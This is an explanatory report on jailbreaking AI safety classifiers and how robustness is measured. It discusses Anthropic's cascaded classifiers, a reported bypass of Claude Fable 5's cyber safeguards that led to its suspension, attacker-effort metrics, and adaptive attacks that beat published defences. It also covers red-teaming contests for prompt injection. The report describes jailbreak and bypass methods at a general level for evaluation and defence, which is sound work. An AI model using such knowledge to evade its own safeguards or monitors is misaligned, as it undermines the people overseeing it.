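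Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points as the baseline. The drop is only about a third when compared with the older design's refusal rate of 0.073% in Cunningham's own measurements. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. The rates also come from different periods. Anthropic measured the final system for a month from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" run in which the classifiers scored real conversations.

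The rate also applies only to that model, those rules and that threshold. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has much stricter filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the system switched the journalist to a less capable model when he asked "What is protein?" Anthropic fixed that case before the article appeared.

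### Attacks from outside the bounty programme

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the final system. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The five vulnerabilities found in the cascade therefore reflect what paid volunteers could do, and people with more skill and better tools could do more. The paper reports no comparable expert effort against the final system, so the absence of a known universal jailbreak for it may be partly due to who attacked it.

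In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The attack triggered a relatively large number of flags while finding these jailbreaks. An operator can use such flags as a warning by looking for patterns across many conversations, but a classifier that judges each conversation separately cannot.

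Anthropic has since added a layer that could support such monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to briefly assess the conversation after each answer. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Like the probe, this reuses computation already done, because the conversation is still in the model's working memory and the assessment needs only a few extra tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones.

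A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 classifiers refused, but it is tolerable here because the flag informs a review and does not itself block an answer. The comparison with another classifier cannot count harmful conversations that both missed. There is some evidence that the methods do not overlap completely, however. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped them improve their other classifiers.

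A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Cunningham and colleagues list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, after finding that software errors could be as effective as a jailbreak. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much larger gap, which Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report. The company's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors.

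## Claude Fable 5 and the demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after release, because researchers at Amazon had got past one of its safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. During the withdrawal, officials, Anthropic and security experts argued publicly about how reliable a harm classifier has to be before a company may depend on it.

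### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on competing AI systems.

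Anthropic had reason to keep Mythos 5, the unguarded version, restricted. In a test based on known flaws in Firefox, it wrote a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic had previously released to the public, succeeded in 8.8%. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

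The cyber safeguards follow the design of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, in which a probe checks all traffic and a second classifier checks whatever the probe flags. When they block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers in Fable 5's place. On a benchmark for writing exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Because those runs measured ability, the 99% detection rate is little evidence of how well the safeguards detect people who are trying to avoid them.

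Anthropic relied on red-teaming to test whether the safeguards could be bypassed. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It had also tuned them to be cautious, and Opus 4.8 took over in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted by mistake, not a false positive rate.

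### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June, after the administration asked Amazon for feedback.

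The next day senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei replied that they had mistaken a narrow weakness for a general one. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and quotes one who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

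The order, an export restriction, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

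### Which layer failed

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers that interrupt a conversation. It also monitors traffic for patterns of misuse and keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers were the layer that failed, letting Fable 5 do work that they would normally have passed to Opus 4.8. The model's own training is unlikely to be at fault, because Mythos 5 has the same weights and Anthropic offers it to defenders for this kind of work. The post does not specify whether the probe failed to flag the work or the second classifier overruled the probe.

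How bad the failure was depends on what the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic uses them to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders carry out. They also block a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic calls the safety margin. As with the strict threshold on Redwood's story filter, a request has to look very safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material.

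Anthropic called Amazon's finding a borderline case of this kind, involving only routine defensive work, but that description is questionable. Anthropic's own explanation of the classifiers gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, not a probably harmless one, and code that demonstrates an exploit seems even closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic does say that a minor jailbreak can extend to ambiguous requests, but in that case the margin did not cover the whole error.

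Anthropic's better evidence concerns how much the bypass would help an attacker. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration. The classifiers had therefore failed to block help that was already widely available.

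### How serious each side thought it was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor from the start. Its 12 June statement described a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit demonstration, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. Anthropic also objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She denied in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the report showed a bypass. She wrote that the researchers tested the model on code with publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws, and that the model did what defenders need it to do every day. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed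 the risk of attackers using it.

Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reader, but others reached similar conclusions. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, as saying that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Administration officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical argument.

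The government's order gave no details of its security concern, so most of what is known about its view comes from unnamed officials. They talked less about the vulnerabilities than about Anthropic's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), one official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Others complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a clearinghouse that could have reviewed it. The clearinghouse was planned under an executive order of 2 June, and participation was supposed to be voluntary.

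Officials also distrusted Anthropic before the bypass. The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product* reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials were considering export controls before Amazon called. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name, and said the government first threatened controls on the day it imposed them.

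This history helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though its users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and so gained nothing from a bypass. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, also suspected a political motive and asked whether the decision rested on objective security concerns, given the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic.

There is a better argument for the government than the ones its officials made in public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the classifiers are the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release unguarded. Anthropic had presented the classifiers as its strongest safeguards ever, and an outside team got something past them within days. This leak was harmless, since a weaker model could do the same task, but the next one might not be, and officials had to decide within about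 a day.

A weakness of the argument is that a narrow bypass is little evidence that a broad one exists. Every deployed safeguard has narrow gaps, and red-teamers had searched for a universal jailbreak for thousands of hours without finding one. Anthropic and the outside experts were judging how much an attacker would gain from the bypass, while the officials were judging whether they could still trust a company's assurances about its safeguards. A harmless failure can damage that trust almost as much as a harmful one.

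### The White House's condition

During the suspension, an official told the Post that to get the controls lifted, Anthropic would have to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable 5's protections "to prevent it from being jailbroken". The second condition could mean better classifiers or, read strictly, classifiers that nobody could bypass.

No developer knows how to build safeguards that cannot be bypassed. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cites OpenAI's warning that prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, may never be fully solved. Anthropic suspected that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, hardly any new model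 could be released. Newly trained attackers kept beating KataGo after each repair, which supports Anthropic's doubt about perfect resistance.

Moussouris objected even to the mild version. She argued that nobody could block this behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, because the skill is the same whoever uses it. Stamos organized an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could find the same flaws, so the order took a tool away from defenders and hardly hindered attackers. This argument would hold even if perfect classifiers were possible, because someone would still have to decide whether finding a vulnerability counts as harm.

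Someone who accepts that perfect safeguards are impossible may still conclude that Fable 5 should stay restricted if they believe that a single failure could be catastrophic. According to The Decoder, Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it exposed dangerous scientific knowledge. Anthropic replied that its other layers of safeguards keep the risk comparable to that of models already on the market. It also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process based on technical facts, and said this order did not follow such a process.

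### What changed before the return

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

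The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

This was one round of adversarial training, and the 99% measures only how well that round fixed the error that prompted it. Anthropic's post gives no figure for variants of Amazon's technique, although attack variants defeated KataGo's repairs.

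The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Anthropic had already made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5's launch than for any earlier model. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to people who repair software.

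Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they considered both versions extraordinarily strong, including the earlier one, whose failure had led to the recall. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, set up a team to watch for such reports around the clock, and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic predicted in the same announcement that people would find many more minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. The government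 had thus let Fable 5 return without the guarantee that the strict reading of its condition required.

### The safeguards since July

Defenders were dissatisfied with the result. After the return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders from finding bugs while their adversaries kept working. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, and wrote that the wider margin would inevitably cause frustration. It also reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the episode, had chosen a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models.

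Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and adjusted the safeguards again. The new model is better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the classifiers still block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at its June launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Regular users may have noticed a larger improvement, because the July classifier had added more false alarms to Fable 5 after launch.

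Anthropic also wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This differs from its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

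## Measuring robustness by attacker effort and residual failure rate

Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards with two kinds of figures. It reported that the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, which implies a residual failure rate (the share of a set of inputs on which a hardened system still fails) below 1%. It also measured attacker effort, reporting that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Either measure can improve without the other. Redwood's final classifier missed injuries in ordinary stories about as often as the baseline did, but contractors took about twice as long to break it.

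A developer can use the failure rate on ordinary inputs to estimate how many errors to expect from users who aren't trying to cause any. Attackers choose their inputs, so the useful measure for them is how much time, skill or money they need to find one that works. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, scored the safety of 39 models in ordinary use and again under jailbreak attacks, and every model scored worse under attack.

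### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a tester tries a system on $n$ inputs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 3,000 clean trials supports a rate below one in 1,000, and Redwood's original target of 99.999% reliability would have needed 300,000 clean outputs.

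Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. If a person could check each output in ten seconds, that would take about 8.3 million hours, or some 4,200 people working for a year. An automated grader is faster, but if it raised a false alarm on one output in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to check. If the grader never recognizes a certain kind of failure, extra trials won't reveal it.

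Even very low failure rates matter for widely used systems. Three million trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day at that rate.

The rule also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the inputs the system will meet in use. Many tests grade a single answer to a single prompt, while real users hold conversations. If a model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time, and each answer were independent, about 18% of 20-answer conversations would contain one. Business Standard reports that Anthropic made a related criticism in a November 2026 paper. The company recommended having one model play the user, so that each question responds to the previous answer, and failing the tested model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. It also warned that refusal rates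 can mislead, since a model can score well by refusing everything about self-harm, even though this helps nobody.

### One vulnerability against thirteen

The same reasoning applies when testers do find failures. Cunningham and colleagues reported 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older classifier design and one in 198,000 on their final system. Those rates, 0.019 and 0.005 per thousand attempts, look like an almost fourfold improvement.

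When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. At 95% confidence, a count of 1 is compatible with a true average from about 0.025 to 5.6. Over 198,000 attempts, that is 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand. A count of 13 is compatible with an average from 6.9 to 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The intervals overlap across most of the older system's range.

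Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. The final system received 22% of the combined attempts on the two systems. If both were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the final system, and the chance of finding at most one there would be about 15%. Had the red-teamers found none, that chance would have been about 4%, so one discovery determines whether most researchers would call the result significant.

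Even this calculation is generous, because red-teamers' attempts are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours on the final system, or about 32 seconds per attempt. At that pace, people are mostly trying variations on ideas they already have. If the 198,000 attempts came from 200 separate ideas, the evidence would be closer to one success in 200 than to one in 198,000. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing which attempts came from the same idea.

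Time to discovery leaves out the attackers who tried and failed. The attacker who found the final system's only vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but attackers spent 1,736 hours on that system in total. The fastest discovery on each system is also a poor basis for comparison, because the older design had 13 discoveries and the final system had one. With more discoveries, at least one is more likely to have been quick, even if the typical time is the same.

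### Minutes, hours, queries and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reports how long its expert red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The team broke the first model's protection against biological misuse in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The finished attacks still worked about equally well on both models.

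These times vary greatly with the attacker's request and the model's developer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads that red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single time for a whole model can therefore be off by a factor of 30, depending on which domain the testers chose.

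Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". A beginner might need months to do what an expert does in seven hours, or might never manage it. Experts also get more done in an hour as their tools improve. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes the team using its own software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts automatically, so an hour of a person's time now includes a lot of machine work. If a model released next year also takes seven hours to break, it might still be much better defended than today's, because the attackers might have got faster.

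Published jailbreak times also go out of date when developers change the system. In AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the public never used the system in quite the form AISI had tested. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

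Counting queries measures effort without specifying who is attacking. Queries are also the form of effort a defender can observe, and each one gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. In its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI safety company Gray Swan reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

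Independence between attempts is again doubtful, and assuming it could either overstate or understate the success of repeated attacks. Similar attempts tend to fail together, but a person who learns from each refusal improves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. A single-attempt rate is reasonable for comparing models against casual attackers, but testing them against determined attackers requires following each attacker for longer.

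### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

Money is the most convenient unit for attacker effort because it can combine computing, access fees and labour. In July 2026 FAR.AI ranked four leading models by what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each. It catalogued more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 attacks composed with expert guidance against each model. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

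| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok's weakest domain, cyber, cost only $24 to jailbreak. The headline prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could do far better. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the share rose from 2% to 46%.

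The ranking is more informative than most developers' own figures because every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions. A 50-fold to 250-fold difference in price is too large for small changes in the method to explain. The top of the ranking is less certain. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks assembled in the same random way from the same techniques, and it gives no limit for techniques outside the catalogue. FAR.AI acknowledges that it held some attacks back and left the more complex and expensive ones out of the first version of its standard, and it presents a clean result as a minimum requirement, not a certificate of security.

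According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks before release, and FAR.AI tested the public model, so these fixes may explain some of the difference between AISI's and FAR.AI's results. But AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar attacks. The effort specialists need to develop attacks for one model is also a different measure from the effort a program needs to recombine known attacks.

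The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they do not measure whether the answers would have helped him. They do not reflect the severity of a jailbreak either. Rohin Shah, who now leads safety work at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are much more severe than others.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale

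The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, addressed severity in a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3:

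| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

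The first two scores measure severity and the other two likelihood. Their sum gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain matters most and limits how much the others can change it. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use still rates low if it only gives people what they could get elsewhere. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies.

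The scale would favour Anthropic in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, so Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain. But the officials who ordered the recall were worried about what the next bypass might allow, which the scale cannot measure because it rates known jailbreaks one at a time.

The Forum's draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July, according to Tom's Hardware, which could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. That matters because the Forum's members would be rating failures of their own products. Barton-Cooper complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies already assess outsiders' reports privately and have an incentive to play down their severity. A public scale would at least give companies and outside reporters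 shared terms for arguing about severity.

The baseline for capability gain moves as other models improve. A jailbreak that scores 3 this year could score 0 in two years because freely available tools have caught up, even if nobody has fixed it. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which reports are urgent, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for tracking whether a company's safeguards are getting stronger. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

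### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Counting failures does not work when they are too rare to appear in any feasible test. Researchers have taken two approaches to estimating the failure rate in such cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts worst-case behavior from the near misses that a test usually contains even when it finds no failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing a given bad answer, even if it produced a good one in testing. Testers can estimate $p$ by repeating the query many times, or calculate it for a particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then use the queries with the highest values of $p$ to estimate how the highest $p$ grows as the number of queries rises. Statisticians also use this method, extreme value theory,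 to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The calculation uses a rescaled version of $p$:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),\qquad \ln \Pr(\psi>t)\approx at+b .$$

For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a level $t$ falls roughly linearly as $t$ rises, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the worst test cases. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by roughly the same factor.

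Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.001% chance of producing a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The values of $-\ln p$ are 11.5 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.6. Extrapolating with the same factor gives 4.1 for one query in 10,000 and 2.5 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1.6% and 8%. A developer who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no bad answers, but should expect at least one of 100,000 users' queries to fail about one time in 12 when asked repeatedly.

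Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. With a million test queries, the forecasts would reach a billion. They depend on the trend staying linear and on later queries coming from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt violates the second condition.

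ARC's research on low-probability estimation, part of the plan that Christiano's and Hubinger's arguments led to, uses the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two families of methods on small models for which they could obtain reliable answers by brute force. One extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The other is importance sampling, which searches for likely failures and weights each one to correct for the oversampling:

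$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)} .$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs in real use and $Q$ is the one the testers sample from. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in one in a million inputs from $P$ and one in ten from $Q$. Out of 1,000 samples from $Q$, about 100 fail. Each failure gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1=10^{-5}$, so the estimated failure rate in real use is about one in a million. Sampling from $P$ would take about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

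Both families beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Like red-teaming, however, importance sampling leaves out any failure that the search never finds. If the model in the example also failed on a second phrase that the testers had not discovered, the estimate would stay at one in a million however often that phrase came up in use. In principle, extrapolating from internal activity does not have this weakness.

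### How a weak attacker makes a defence look strong

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to break a system, as in the KataGo experiments, but a failed attack leaves that effort unknown. The system may be robust, or the attacker may have used the wrong method or had too few resources or too little skill. Developers who test their own defences have little reason to investigate which explanation is correct.

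In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The team adapted general-purpose search methods to each defence and gave them more computing power. More than 90% of attacks then succeeded against most of the defences. The original evaluations had largely used attacks that predated the defence, which can fail simply because they were not designed for it.

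Changing the budget alone can have a similar effect, as it did when Tamber and colleagues lengthened their search against a hardened retriever, so a curve of attack success against budget is more useful than a single rate. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test ended too early.

A flat curve is better evidence, but it can also mean that the search is stuck, as probably happened with some of KataGo's adversaries. Testers can partly check for this by restarting the attack from different points and by running it on an undefended system, where it should succeed easily. Even if it does, the attack might depend on a feature that the defence happened to remove, which an attacker who knew about the defence would work around.

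Testing with stronger attackers costs more, so developers have to decide how much to spend before they accept a result that shows no failures. The bounty hunters' failure to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage cascade is more relevant to a safeguard meant to stop amateurs, while the outside experts' success matters more if a well-funded group might attack the system. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent of those experts is a policy trained against it for longer than the developer plans to train.

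## Human, tool-assisted and model-generated adversarial examples

Attacks used to test an evaluator also provide examples for its next round of training. Developers get these adversarial examples from people who write them by hand, people using software that suggests changes, and language models. Much of the recent evidence comes from attacks on chatbots and agents rather than evaluators, but developers collect the examples in the same ways.

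| | People alone | People with tools | Trained attacker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per example | Minutes to many hours of work | 13 to 22 minutes in Redwood's project | Very little once training is paid for |
| Variety | Wide across a crowd, narrow for each person | Narrow if people reuse one trick | Narrow unless training rewards variety |
| Blatancy of the failures | Depends on instructions and pay | Often borderline | Depends on what the judge rewards |
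| Who supplies the label | Other people or a program | Other people | Usually another model, sometimes a program |

### From classifier data to public competitions

Collecting adversarial examples from people predates chatbots. Ziegler and colleagues compare their story filter with work by Dinan and colleagues (2019), who used human-written attacks to strengthen an offensive-speech classifier. Later projects built test sets for reading and reasoning by having people try to fool a current model. Most of those tasks were hard enough for the models of the time that people could find errors unaided. Redwood built its rewriting tool because its classifier had become too hard to fool by hand.

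Public competitions now supply far more attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, or one for every 29 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

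That is less than $5 in prize money per success, excluding the cost of running the contest and the participants' mostly unpaid time. The price also depends on the target. Anthropic paid $55,000 for four successes in its 2025 demonstration.

A large set of attacks can contain few distinct ideas. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They searched the successful attacks for groups of near-duplicates that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who trained on these attacks without removing near-duplicates would mostly teach the model to recognize that person's template.

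### What payment per success encourages

Paying human attackers for each success encourages them to repeat themselves. A contractor who earns $10 per successful attack might need an hour to find a new tactic but only five minutes to apply an old one to a new case. Repeating the old tactic would then earn $120 an hour, and looking for a new one would earn $10. *STAR* (2024) observes that human attackers drift towards familiar or easy weaknesses anyway, and that rewarding easily identified harms amplifies the tendency.

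The drift towards borderline cases has a similar cause. To succeed, an example must be missed by the classifier and judged harmful by a person. Both are easiest to achieve near the edge of the definition of harm, where a slight change in wording can change either the classifier's output or the person's judgment. If every accepted example pays the same, a blatant failure that took all day to find earns no more than a doubtful one.

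Developers can change these incentives in several ways:

- **Retraining often.** A trick stops paying once the model has learned it, and Ziegler thought Redwood should have retrained its classifier more often.
- **Showing attackers the labels.** Feedback of this kind may have helped Redwood's contractors submit clearer injuries.
- **Paying for severity.** A graded reward, based for example on how detailed a harmful answer is, gives attackers a reason to go beyond the first output that barely counts.
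- **Assigning the ground to cover.** *STAR* discusses instructions with parameters, which let organizers send people to different parts of the problem, and rewards that rise for more important discoveries.

Some incentives improve one quality of the data at the expense of another. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. The organizers meant this rule to keep people innovating. It gives participants a reason to continue after their first success, but it rewards shortening a known attack as much as inventing a new one.

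Difficulty also determines where examples accumulate. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which 217 of 504 registrants took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Such a contest therefore yields the least data on the strongest defences, where developers need it most.

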